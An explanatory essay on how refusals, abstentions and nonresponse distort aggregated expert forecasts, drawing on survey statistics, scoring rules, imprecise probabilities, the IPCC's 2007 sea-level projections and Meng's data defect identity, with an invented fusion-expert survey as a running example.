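# What refusals and nonresponse reveal in expert forecasting

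## How an expert's forecast goes missing

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for their judgment about something nobody yet knows, such as the chance of a flu pandemic within ten years, the date of a technical milestone, or the range in which next year's inflation will fall. Officials and researchers use it when they have to decide before better data exist. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines it in terms of "carefully reasoned judgments" from experts about their own field. Experts often give these judgments as probability distributions, spreading 100% of their belief over the possible values instead of naming just one. Morgan, who teaches engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that nobody should treat elicitation as a cheap substitute for doing the science.

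Organisers usually ask several experts for forecasts and then combine them. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes one procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert looks into the question alone and gives an anonymous probability, with a lower and an upper bound and written reasons. The experts then see one another's numbers and reasons and discuss them, including the case against their own view. Each gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these by a formula, without requiring the experts to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same protocol to quantify the risks of AI systems.

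An aggregate forecast combines many forecasts into one. The simplest formulas are the mean and the median, though some organisers give more weight to experts with a good record. Suppose three experts say 5%, 10% and 60%. Their mean is 25% and their median is 10%. If the expert who said 60% had not answered, both figures would have been 7.5%. An aggregate includes only the experts who answered, and organisers rarely hear from everyone they ask.

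### One hundred invitations

In a hypothetical survey, a research institute emails 100 fusion scientists and engineers to ask, among other things, for the probability that a fusion plant will sell electricity to a public grid before 2045. The survey has two rounds, with a discussion in between.

| What happens | Experts lost | Experts left |
|---|---|---|
| The institute sends the invitations | | 100 |
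| The expert never replies | 55 | 45 |
| The expert writes back to decline | 5 | 40 |
| The expert takes part but skips the fusion question | 4 | 36 |
| The expert ticks "don't know" | 3 | 33 |
| The expert leaves the number blank and objects in the comment box | 1 | 32 |
| The expert gives a first forecast but doesn't return for round two | 8 | 24 |

Sixty of the hundred gave no answers at all, which is unit nonresponse. Fifty-five of them never replied, and it is hard to tell why. The address may be dead, or the email may be in a spam folder. Some will have opened the questionnaire, looked around and closed it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Interviewers who go door to door can more easily tell the reasons apart, and the U.S.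 Census Bureau's *Requirements for Calculating and Reporting Response Rates* have separate counts for households that refused and those where no one was home.

The five who wrote back refused. A refusal is a deliberate decision not to give a forecast, as distinct from not seeing the question or not finishing it. Suppose three said they lacked time and two wrote that nobody can honestly put a probability on commercial fusion. Those two refused on principle, and they may have a point. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan discusses the problem that on some topics no experts know enough to make informed predictions.

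Forty people took part, and eight of them gave no usable answer to the fusion question, which is called item nonresponse. The three who ticked "don't know" abstained, since they could have given a forecast and chose not to. The four who left the question blank may also have abstained, or they may have skipped it by accident. The person who objected in the comment box holds the same view as the two who refused by email, yet the institute will record that person as a participant with one missing answer and the other two as people who never took part. The difference may depend on how much the invitation revealed. If the first email names the question, people who object to it will decline the invitation. If the email only mentions "the future of energy", they will come across the question partway through the form.

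Eight people also dropped out after forecasting in round one. Organisers can hide dropout without reporting a false number. NORC, which runs general survey panels, criticises some of its competitors in *Response rate transparency in panels* for leaving departed members out of the calculation, which makes the response rate look better than it is. The institute could do the same by reporting that 24 of 32 experts, or 75%, answered in round two, when only 24% of those invited did. Dropout can also look like persuasion. If the eight who left had given higher probabilities than the rest, the average would fall between rounds even if no one changed their mind, and a reader would attribute the fall to the discussion.

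Compared with the real surveys, the invented survey loses too few people at the first step and too many later. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took part, but 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even the most-skipped one, about the years until AI could automate the job of AI researcher, was answered by 90%. (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of AI Impacts' 2024 round.) *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of AI researchers about machine consciousness, in which 6.2% of the people emailed got past the first question and 86.3% of those finished. In both surveys, nearly all the loss is unit nonresponse, where the organisers know least about the person.

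*Standard Definitions*, the manual of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), cautions that a response rate alone doesn't establish how much error nonresponse has caused, or whether it has caused any. A rate of 6% or 15% therefore isn't enough to judge a survey's quality. Twenty-four fusion experts could represent a hundred well if the other seventy-six think as they do. The important question is why the answers are missing, and whether the reason is related to what the answers would have been.

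### When a gap carries information

Statisticians sort the reasons for missing data into three classes that go back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which shows when an analyst can ignore the process that made the data go missing. Every person has some probability of answering, called their response propensity, and the classes differ in what that propensity depends on.

Forecasts are missing completely at random when every expert is equally likely to give one. Organisers can arrange this deliberately. AI Impacts had more questions than any researcher would answer, so it showed most of them to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents. The blanks can look like skipped questions, but chance alone determined who saw them. The smaller sample makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them. Forecasts are rarely missing completely at random outside such designs, and *Concepts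 of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook explanation of the three classes, describes this one as convenient but often unrealistic.

"Missing at random" is a misleading name, because the propensity to respond does vary between groups the analyst can identify, though it is the same for everyone within a group. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as researchers overall, and they expected human-level machine intelligence earlier, so the uncorrected aggregate date is somewhat too late. If the decision to reply is unrelated to the forecast within the Asian-educated group and within the rest, the analyst can correct this by counting each Asian-educated reply about 1.19 times (1 divided by 0.84). The correction is possible because the analyst knows where both respondents and nonrespondents studied.

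Forecasts are missing not at random when the chance that an expert responds still depends on the forecast itself after the analyst has adjusted for everything on record. Suppose two fusion engineers are the same age and work in the same laboratory. One thinks the chance of a plant by 2045 is 2%, finds the question silly and deletes the email. The other thinks it is 40% and answers the same afternoon. The institute's files show no difference between them, so reweighting by age or employer can't recover the 2% forecast. Real cases exist. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to tens of thousands of people and gave those who didn't want to take its survey a link for saying why. Twelve answered, and two of them said they partly wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how common this is, and AI Impacts thinks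 it is probably rare.

An analyst can't tell from the answers collected whether a gap is repairable, because the evidence that would settle the question is missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends gathering more facts about why people didn't answer, or recomputing the result under several assumptions about them to see how much it changes.

### Believing and being right

How much this matters depends on whether the institute wants to know what fusion experts believe or wants the most accurate forecast of whether a plant will be selling power by 2045. People often confuse these goals because the same questionnaire serves both.

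If a survey aims to measure opinion, every missing expert matters, including those who would have guessed badly. AI Impacts defends its survey partly on this ground. People had often assumed or said that nobody working in AI worried about human extinction, and researchers' guesses could refute that even if they were unreliable as forecasts. On this view, an expert who thinks "maybe 40%, but I really have no idea" still belongs to the population, and the survey should include that 40%.

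If the aim is accuracy, the population drops out of the picture. What counts is the gap between the aggregate and the event, and for this forecasters need a measure. The usual one is the Brier score, after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. Write each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and average over the questions. For a forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened and 30% to something that didn't:

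(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Brier score = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The original formula, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, and a forecaster who had said 30% each time would have scored 0.42. On the 0-to-1 scale these become 0.095 and 0.21. Brier remarked that someone who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself", and he wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they thought.

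Suppose that, of the forty fusion experts in round one, the 32 who gave a number averaged 10%, and the other eight would each have said 40% if pressed. All forty together would have averaged 16%, so the abstentions make the reported 10% six points too low as a measure of what the participants believe. The 10% may well still be the better forecast. If no plant sells power by 2045, its squared error is 0.010, against 0.026 for the 16%. If a plant does sell power, the errors are 0.81 and 0.71. One event can't show whether abstention improves accuracy in general. Over many questions, it does if the forecasts people withhold would have been worse than the ones they give.

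There is some evidence that people are more accurate when they choose which questions to answer. In *Making a Wiser Crowd*, Bennett, Benjamin, Mistry and colleagues (2018) showed people 100 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each. Some participants chose 25 to answer, and others got 25 at random. On an easy set of questions, the choosers were right 86% of the time and the others 67%. The researchers then took the majority answer to each question as the crowd's. The choosers' crowd got 82.5% right against 73%, even though nobody had picked seven of the questions and the researchers scored those as coin flips. On a hard set, the choosers' crowd got 58.5% right against 46%. The evidence is shaky, though, because when the researchers repeated the easy version, the choosers' crowd did slightly worse, at 76% against 78.5%. Trivia may also be a poor guide to forecasting. People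 have a fair sense of whether they know which continent is the largest, but it is much less clear whether a physicist has an equally good sense of what they know about electricity markets in 2045.

Some organisers let experts skip estimates. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* covers how well African plants and animals survive under different land uses. Its organisers asked each plant expert for up to 297 estimates, covering 33 species groups in nine land uses, but let experts fill in only the part they knew about.

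Experts who opt out of a forecast may know more than those who stay, although letting people opt out is based on the opposite assumption. In the experiment in *Majority rule can help solve difficult tasks* (2023), participants could leave a group vote in exchange for a reward, and confident members did so out of self-interest. Majority voting could still help on difficult tasks, but a forecasting survey that loses its best-informed people is not guaranteed the same benefit.

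Abstention also makes it harder to compare individual experts. Hanea and colleagues point out that a Brier score depends partly on how uncertain the events were, which has nothing to do with skill, so scores are comparable only on the same set of events. An expert who answers only questions about events that happen one time in ten, and always says 10%, will average 0.09, while one who answers only questions about events that happen half the time, and always says 50%, will average 0.25. Neither has shown any ability to tell one case from another, but a ranking by score would put the first far ahead.

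## Why experts decline to give a number

To correct for a missing forecast, an analyst must know something about why the expert left it out. *To Answer or Not to Answer* (2002), by Beatty and Herrmann, explains blank survey answers by what the person knows, whether they judge it good enough to report, and what they want to communicate. This account is useful, but it needs some adapting for forecasts because Beatty and Herrmann had ordinary surveys in mind, with questions about things like income.

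A person asked a question may have an answer ready, be able to recall it with effort, be able to estimate it from other things they know, or have no basis for an estimate. Most people can state their monthly rent immediately, but hardly any fusion scientist has a ready probability that a plant will sell electricity before 2045. A scientist asked for one has to estimate it from what she knows about magnets, licensing and the record of earlier promises, and she has to judge partly for herself whether that knowledge is enough to base an estimate on.

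Suppose an expert arrives at "somewhere around 15%". Whether she writes it down depends on how much precision she thinks the organisers want. If the form allows rough guesses, she can enter 15%. If the answer box has two decimal places and she reads that a ministry will use the results, she may tick "don't know" instead. The same knowledge can therefore produce a number in one survey and a missing answer in another. Beatty and Herrmann stress that some people mistakenly withhold useful information, while others answer without having any.

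An expert may have a number she is happy with but keep it to herself, because sharing it would annoy her employer or because giving any number would seem to endorse the survey. In principle, "don't know" means that she has no adequate answer and a refusal means that she won't share one, but "don't know" is also a polite way to refuse. Someone who dislikes the survey's sponsor may decide not to answer before even thinking about the question.

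### Effort

Forecasting takes more work when the outlook is unclear. In a quiet year, an economist can submit last quarter's inflation forecast with a small change. After an oil shock she has to start again, and a form that took ten minutes takes an afternoon. Economists on standing panels answer less often when uncertainty is high, so organisers lose forecasts when people most want them.

A form that offers "no opinion" makes it easy for a busy person to avoid answering. Survey experts have recommended the option so that people without a view can admit it. Krosnick (2002), in *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys*, asks whether it also discourages people who do have a view from giving it, and says in the chapter's subtitle that such answers are rarely what they appear to be.

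Lack of time isn't always a neutral reason for not answering, though it seems the most harmless one, since busy experts might well give the same forecasts as others. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' survey, points out that someone who says they have no time might have found it if the subject had worried them more. Reminders get answers from some busy experts. In 2022, 8–9% of researchers replied to the survey's first invitations, and repeated reminders raised the figure to about 17%, so many of those who ignored the first email had not decided to refuse.

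### Feeling competent

People are more willing to bet on their judgment in subjects they feel they know. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, tested this with 23 students who rated themselves strong in politics and weak in football, or the reverse. Each student predicted 20 state results in the 1988 US presidential election and 20 football games, and gave a probability of being right for each. The students then ranked sets of three bets: a prediction from their strong subject, a prediction from their weak one, and a draw from a box of numbered chips. By the students' own estimates, the three bets in each set had the same chance of winning, so a student who trusted those estimates should have had no preference. The students preferred their strong subject, which had an average rank of 1.64 (1 was the favourite), compared with 2.12 for the chips and 2.23 for the weak subject.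 In another experiment, students valued bets on familiar topics at $7.12 on average and bets on unfamiliar ones at $5.96, though the two sets had the same expected value.

Heath and Tversky attribute the pattern to credit and blame. Experts can credit their knowledge when a prediction is right and call the result an upset when it is wrong, while a novice seems lucky when right and ignorant when wrong. People therefore have little to gain from predicting outside their own area, and they risk embarrassment. Survey respondents can avoid that risk by leaving the question blank. A plasma physicist might be willing to forecast when a reactor will produce more energy than it consumes, yet skip a question about selling power to the grid because the answer also depends on electricity prices.

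The students' bets suggest that the forecasts people withhold for this reason are not the bad ones. Predictions from the strong subject came true 60% of the time, those from the weak subject 64%, and the chips paid out 69% of the time. The students were overconfident in both subjects, and more so in the one they thought they knew. Because the bets in each set carried the same stated probability, the results show that a forecast of, say, 80% was more inflated in the strong subject, not that the students knew less about it. A survey that collects forecasts only from people who feel competent may get answers that are better informed but also more overconfident.

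Students betting a few dollars are in a different situation from professors answering a survey. Heath and Tversky note that when people expect an expert to know all the facts, a mistake probably embarrasses the expert more than it would a novice. A professor of fusion engineering might therefore be warier than a graduate student of answering a question about fusion.

Comparison with others matters too. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that people disliked vague bets when they saw them next to clear ones, but this dislike seemed to vanish when they judged a single bet in isolation. They argue that comparing oneself with more knowledgeable people also produces the dislike. If that carries over to surveys, an invitation that lists eminent panel members could put off less eminent experts. In three experiments, Moore and colleagues (2010) separated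 felt competence from dislike of unknown odds and found strong evidence that each has its own effect.

### A range with no favourite number

Someone may know a subject well, have time to answer, and still have no single number to give. Suppose that a fusion engineer's belief about the 2045 question is an imprecise probability: a range from 10% to 40%, with no value inside it that she prefers. A colleague offers her a ticket, priced at £25, that pays £100 if a plant sells power in time. When she declines, he offers to buy the same ticket from her for £25, so that she would owe him the £100. Her average gain or loss depends on where in the range the truth lies:

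| | If the chance is 10% | If the chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the ticket for £25 | loses £15 | gains £15 |
| She sells the ticket for £25 | gains £15 | loses £15 |

Suppose an engineer thinks the probability of an event could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and she refuses either to buy or to sell, for £25, a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens. A traditional way to measure belief, which Heath and Tversky trace to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is to find the odds at which a person doesn't mind which of two bets they hold. Someone whose probability was exactly 25% wouldn't mind either side of this bet, and a £1 discount would persuade them to buy. The discount doesn't persuade the engineer, because her expected result at £24 still ranges from a £14 loss to a £16 gain. She won't buy until the price falls to £10, or sell until it rises to £40. She is following a cautious and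 consistent rule, which is to bet only when the bet looks good at every probability she takes seriously.

A survey that asks for one number puts her in the same position. Suppose that the organisers score answers with the Brier score. If the chance of the event is *p* and she writes *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Lower is better, and the right-hand side is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so someone with a single probability does best by reporting it. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. But the engineer has no single *p*, only a range from 10% to 40%. Each number in that range is the best report if it is the true chance, so the rule gives her no reason to choose one over another.

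If she has to answer and wants to guard against the worst case, she will write 40%. Her expected score is then 0.24 at worst, compared with 0.2625 if she writes 25%. On questions about unlikely events, organisers who insist on a number may therefore push cautious people towards the top of their range. Some other scoring rules have a similar effect.

Letting the engineer report a range doesn't solve the problem, because no way of scoring ranges rewards both her honesty and that of a colleague who believes a single number. If the organisers score "10% to 40%" by averaging the scores of its two ends, where lower is better, she gets 0.585 if a plant sells power and 0.085 if none does. Writing 25% would give her 0.5625 or 0.0625, which is better in both cases, so she has a reason to hide her uncertainty. If the organisers instead score the range at 0.55 and 0.06, no single number does better in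 both cases. But a colleague who believes exactly 25% can then expect 0.1875 if he tells the truth and 0.1825 if he claims the range, so he has a reason to fake uncertainty. The organisers can avoid both problems only by giving the range exactly the same score as some single number, and then nobody has a reason to prefer the honest answer.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with imprecise probabilities* (2012) that no continuous scoring rule that gives each forecast a single real number can be strictly proper for forecasts stated as ranges. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalise the theorem in *Scoring imprecise credences* and argue from it that rational beliefs cannot be imprecise if what makes beliefs rational is their closeness to the truth.

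*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) offers a partial way around the theorem by involving the decision-maker who will use the forecast. This person needs a method for turning a range into a decision, perhaps averaging over the range or preparing for its worst case. Telling the forecaster which method will be used resolves her indecision about how to weigh the range, but also lets her tailor her report to that method. The decision-maker therefore announces only the probability of using each method, and the score depends on which one is drawn at random. Singh and colleagues prove that an honest range is then the forecaster's unique best report. They also find that without any such communication, the original impossibility result still holds.

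When an engineer leaves a probability question blank, the survey's organisers can guess that she is unsure, but they can't tell whether her range is 10% to 40% or 1% to 90%. Asking for a lower and an upper bound, as the IDEA protocol does, would record the difference, though it wouldn't reward her for giving accurate bounds.

### Rejecting the question

Other experts decline because they think nobody could answer with a number. Keynes (1937) made the classic case for this view in his article *The General Theory of Employment*. He did not count roulette as uncertain in his sense, and he considered the weather only moderately uncertain. But for the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention, he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" and concluded, "We simply do not know." The date of commercial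 fusion would be uncertain in the same sense.

Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as treating uncertainty as a matter of degree, with quantifiable risk as the special case. On this reading, people can still have grounds for belief when they can't calculate a probability. A follower of Keynes could have refused to put a probability on war in 1937 and still had a good deal to report about how it might start.

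In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply a narrower version of the objection to forecasts of human extinction from AI. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past event is similar enough. The second is to derive the number from a theory. This works for asteroids because physics links the frequent small impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, but judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

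They also argue that trusting the forecasters with the best records wouldn't help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully, and the other never goes below 1%, and so hugely overstates the rarest risks. Using the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. A good record on elections therefore can't show whether someone's 1% estimate for extinction should have been one in a million.

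They object to using these numbers in public policy, but not to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise. They favour forecasting AI milestones and agree that one-off events can have probabilities in principle. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) keeps to this position. It recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and build society's resilience instead of acting on estimates of catastrophe.

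The main reply is that someone still has to guess when experts decline to estimate. Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future. A government that decides whether to rush or regulate a technology has taken a view of its benefits and harms, even if nobody wrote it down. Where no trustworthy model exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide, though she would treat the results as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis. Keynes conceded much of this in his next sentence, where he observes that the need to act makes people behave as if they had calculated the probabilities.

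The same objection applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman defends numerical probabilities in foreign policy on similar grounds in *War and Chance* (2019). There is also evidence that precise numbers carry information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues, reports that several hundred thousand forecasts from a geopolitical tournament became less accurate when rounded to the coarse categories that intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" and "very likely". The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author, argues that geopolitical events are less unique than they look. A Greek exit from the euro had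 no precedent, but Narayanan and Kapoor quote him placing it in wider classes, such as countries leaving international agreements.

This is good evidence for questions that resolve within months, where forecasters can learn from their mistakes. It shows little about extinction or about technology in 2045, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's arithmetic, the same kind of evidence may never arrive for the rarest risks. Grace's argument doesn't depend on a track record, but it shows only that someone has to act on a guess, not that a given expert's guess is any better than the official's. An expert who doubts that their guess would be better can reasonably decline to give a number.

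Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser have also suggested a compromise in which forecasters report both a number and how firm it is. Two forecasts of 5% can deserve very different treatment if one has solid evidence behind it and the other doesn't. Some principled objectors might accept a form that let them report both.

Experts who refuse on principle to give a number can still indicate whether they would expect it to be high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of extinction risk are too high. If people who agree with them stay out of a survey, the missing answers are probably lower than the ones collected. Keynes's position that "we simply do not know" gives no such indication, because it applies equally to an estimate of 0.1% and one of 50%.

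### Reputation and confidentiality

Some experts have a number but withhold it because they think revealing it would harm them. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) describes being challenged to name another scientist who shared his view that sea level could rise by more than a metre this century. He couldn't immediately name one, although private conversations and emails had convinced him that colleagues were deeply worried about the ice sheets. He blames "scientific reticence". He suspects that colleagues remembered John Mercer, a glaciologist who warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate disastrously, and concluded that caution was better for their careers. If Hansen was right, the missing forecasts were higher than the published ones. But his evidence is his own impression of those conversations and emails, and he was looking for support for his view.

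Employers can also forbid experts from giving outside forecasts. An engineer at a fusion company may know that its prototype is two years behind schedule, or that it is ahead, and an honest date would reveal this. Her silence doesn't indicate which, unless the firm enforces its rule selectively. Silence that hides bad news is better documented among financial analysts, some of whom stop covering a company instead of publishing a pessimistic forecast.

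### The ice that the IPCC left out

Institutions also decline to give numbers. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, projected that sea level in the 2090s would be 18 to 59 cm higher than in 1980–1999, depending on emissions and on the model. The figures were labelled "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

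Ice sheets raise the sea by melting at the surface and by sliding into it faster. Shortly before IPCC (2007) was published, glaciologists had watched glaciers at the edges of Greenland and Antarctica speed up, and their models couldn't yet reproduce it. The IPCC left the full effects of changes in ice flow out of its projections because "a basis in published literature is lacking". It assumed instead that the flow of 1993–2003 would continue unchanged, which added about 3 cm in the warmest scenario. It noted that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the flow grew in step with temperature. It couldn't rule out a larger increase, and it declined to give a best estimate or an upper bound for sea-level rise.

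Many readers took 59 cm as the ceiling. The previous report, in 2001, had given a top figure of 88 cm, so newspapers announced that the IPCC had cut its projection, some of them to as little as 43 cm. Stefan Rahmstorf, a member of the German delegation that had negotiated the summary, objected on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007) that the comparison was false because the 88 cm included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice and the 59 cm did not. Without that allowance, and with the same end date and confidence level, the 2001 figure comes to about 62 cm. The projection had hardly moved, but the ice sheets now looked less predictable. His delegation had proposed removing the ice-flow guess from the table so that readers could see what was missing, but found no support.

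Some people noticed the warning. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a chart for general readers, extends the IPCC's bar upwards to allow for the ice sheets. A news report reposted as Earthdive's *Sea level rise by 2100 ‘below 2m’* mentioned the exclusion, but only after telling readers that the rise would "probably" be between 28 and 43 cm.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved and studied IPCC documents to find out why the number had disappeared. The main cause was the new observations, but the way the IPCC had organised its authors also played a part, since other groups in the same assessment faced similar disagreement and still published wide ranges. O'Reilly and colleagues conclude, in a passage reproduced in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), that the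 caveat was "overshadowed by the numbers, in the minds of many readers". They suggest that the IPCC authors could have published the whole range of possible figures and stressed how little they agreed. Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, would have included even back-of-the-envelope estimates.

The IPCC authors had good reasons for thinking they couldn't give an honest number for rapid ice-sheet change in their 2007 report. But they published a total for sea-level rise, which needed some value for every part, so readers who took 59 cm as the ceiling were in effect accepting 3 cm for rapid ice-sheet change. The IPCC's next report, in 2013, did include an estimate for this change, and its top figure was 98 cm by 2100.

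### What a blank is likely to hide

The IPCC published its reasons, which is more than most people who leave a box empty do. When organisers do learn the motive, it gives them some idea of the forecast they missed:

| Motive | What the missing forecast was probably like | What silence reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Much like the forecasts of similar experts who answered, unless people also skipped the survey because the subject didn't worry them | Usually neither view nor uncertainty; in a crisis, some uncertainty |
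| Feeling less competent than others | Hesitant, but not necessarily worse calibrated than the confident forecasts | Uncertainty, partly about themselves |
| A range with no favourite number | Any value in the range; on unlikely events, perhaps the top of it | Uncertainty, but not how wide the range is or where it lies |
| Objection to the question | For some critics of extinction estimates, lower than the published figures; for a strict follower of Keynes, no number at all | Their view of the question, and sometimes a hint of their view of the event |
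| Reputation | Further from the accepted position than the published forecasts | Their view, if the organisers know which answer would be awkward |
| Employer's confidentiality | Well informed, and as likely to be good news as bad | Neither, unless the employer lets only good news out |
| An institution's authors can't agree or lack published evidence | Widely spread, and in the IPCC's case mostly higher than the value they assumed | Uncertainty, though readers may take it for a forecast of no change |

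## How missing forecasts distort an average

Experts' reasons for not giving a forecast hint at whether the average is too high or too low. Calculating the size of the error requires knowing what forecast each invited expert would give if they answered and how likely they are to answer (their response propensity). Nobody knows both for real experts, so an example of the calculation has to use invented ones.

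Take 100 fusion experts. Half would put the chance of a plant selling power by 2045 at 30%, and half at 10%, so the average of all hundred is 20%. The optimists reply with probability 60% and the sceptics with probability 30%. The institute can expect 30 replies from optimists and 15 from sceptics, which gives an average of

(30 × 30% + 15 × 10%) ÷ 45 = 23.3%

The result is 3.3 points too high as a measure of what the invited experts believe.

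The same calculation works for any group. Write *x* for an expert's forecast and *p* for their propensity. Each expert adds *p* to the expected number of replies and *p* × *x* to the expected total of the forecasts, so the respondents' mean is roughly

average of (*p* × *x*) ÷ average of *p*

The institute wanted the plain average of *x*. Subtracting it gives

bias ≈ [average of (*p* × *x*) − average of *p* × average of *x*] ÷ average of *p*

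The part in square brackets is the covariance of *p* and *x*, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Hence the standard result:

bias ≈ covariance of propensity and forecast ÷ average propensity

For the fusion experts, the average of *p* × *x* is 10.5 and the product of the two averages is 0.45 × 20 = 9. The covariance is the difference, 1.5, and dividing it by 0.45 gives 3.3, as before. The formula is approximate only because the number of replies also depends on chance, which matters little when there are many replies.

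If propensity and forecast are unrelated, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, even when hardly anyone answers. If they are related, the response rate matters through the division. Here are the same hundred experts with different propensities:

| Optimists who reply | Sceptics who reply | Average propensity | Covariance | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 3.3 |
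| 30% | 15% | 22.5% | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 16% | 1% | 8.5% | 0.75 | 8.8 |

If optimists are twice as likely to reply as other experts, halving everyone's chance of replying doesn't change the bias in the average, because the ratio between the groups stays the same. But a fixed gap of 15 percentage points between their response rates biases the average only slightly when most people reply and much more when few do, because the same gap is then a larger ratio. A low response rate therefore doesn't create bias by itself, but it can magnify the effect of a modest difference in willingness to reply.

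### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a way of writing this result that shows how much a large number of replies is worth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces each person's propensity with what they actually did, counting 1 for a reply and 0 for none. The formula then becomes exact. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a column of ones and zeros is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), where *f* is the share who replied. Dividing by *f*, as the covariance formula requires, leaves

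error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the forecasts across everyone invited, including those who never replied, and *ρ* is the correlation between replying and the forecast. Meng calls *ρ* the data defect correlation. The identity holds regardless of why people reply, as long as the recorded answers are what they really think.

The forty participants in the invented fusion survey can be used to check the formula. If all 32 who answered forecast exactly 10% and the eight who didn't would have forecast 40%, then *f* is 0.8, the square root is 0.5 and *σ* is 12 points. Everyone with the lower forecast answered and everyone with the higher one didn't, so *ρ* is −1. The error is −1 × 0.5 × 12, so even with an 80% response rate the average is six points too low, as direct averaging also showed.

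Suppose the response rate is low and the correlation is weak, with *f* = 15%, *ρ* = 0.05 and *σ* = 20 points. Then √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 2.38, and the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 20, or about 2.4 points.

Even a correlation of 0.05 can reflect a noticeable difference in response rates. If half the population holds an opinion and 15% of people respond, a *ρ* of 0.05 means that 16.8% of those who hold the opinion reply, compared with 13.2% of the others. The range of *ρ* also narrows when few people respond. At the same response rate, *ρ* would be only 0.42 even if every respondent held the opinion, which is the most extreme selection possible.

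Meng turns the error into an effective sample size: the number of people in a simple random sample, with everyone replying, that would typically be as far off. The typical error of such a sample is about *σ* ÷ √*n*. Setting that equal to the error in the identity gives

effective sample size ≈ *f* ÷ ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²)

With the numbers above this is 0.15 ÷ (0.85 × 0.0025), or about 71. The number of replies doesn't appear in the formula, only the share, so the answer is 71 however many thousands reply:

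| Invited | Replies | Usual 95% margin of error | Error from selection | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 300 | ±2.3 points | 2.4 points | 71 |
| 20,000 | 3,000 | ±0.7 points | 2.4 points | 71 |
| 200,000 | 30,000 | ±0.2 points | 2.4 points | 71 |

The largest survey is no more accurate than the smallest, but its published margin of error is a tenth as wide. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

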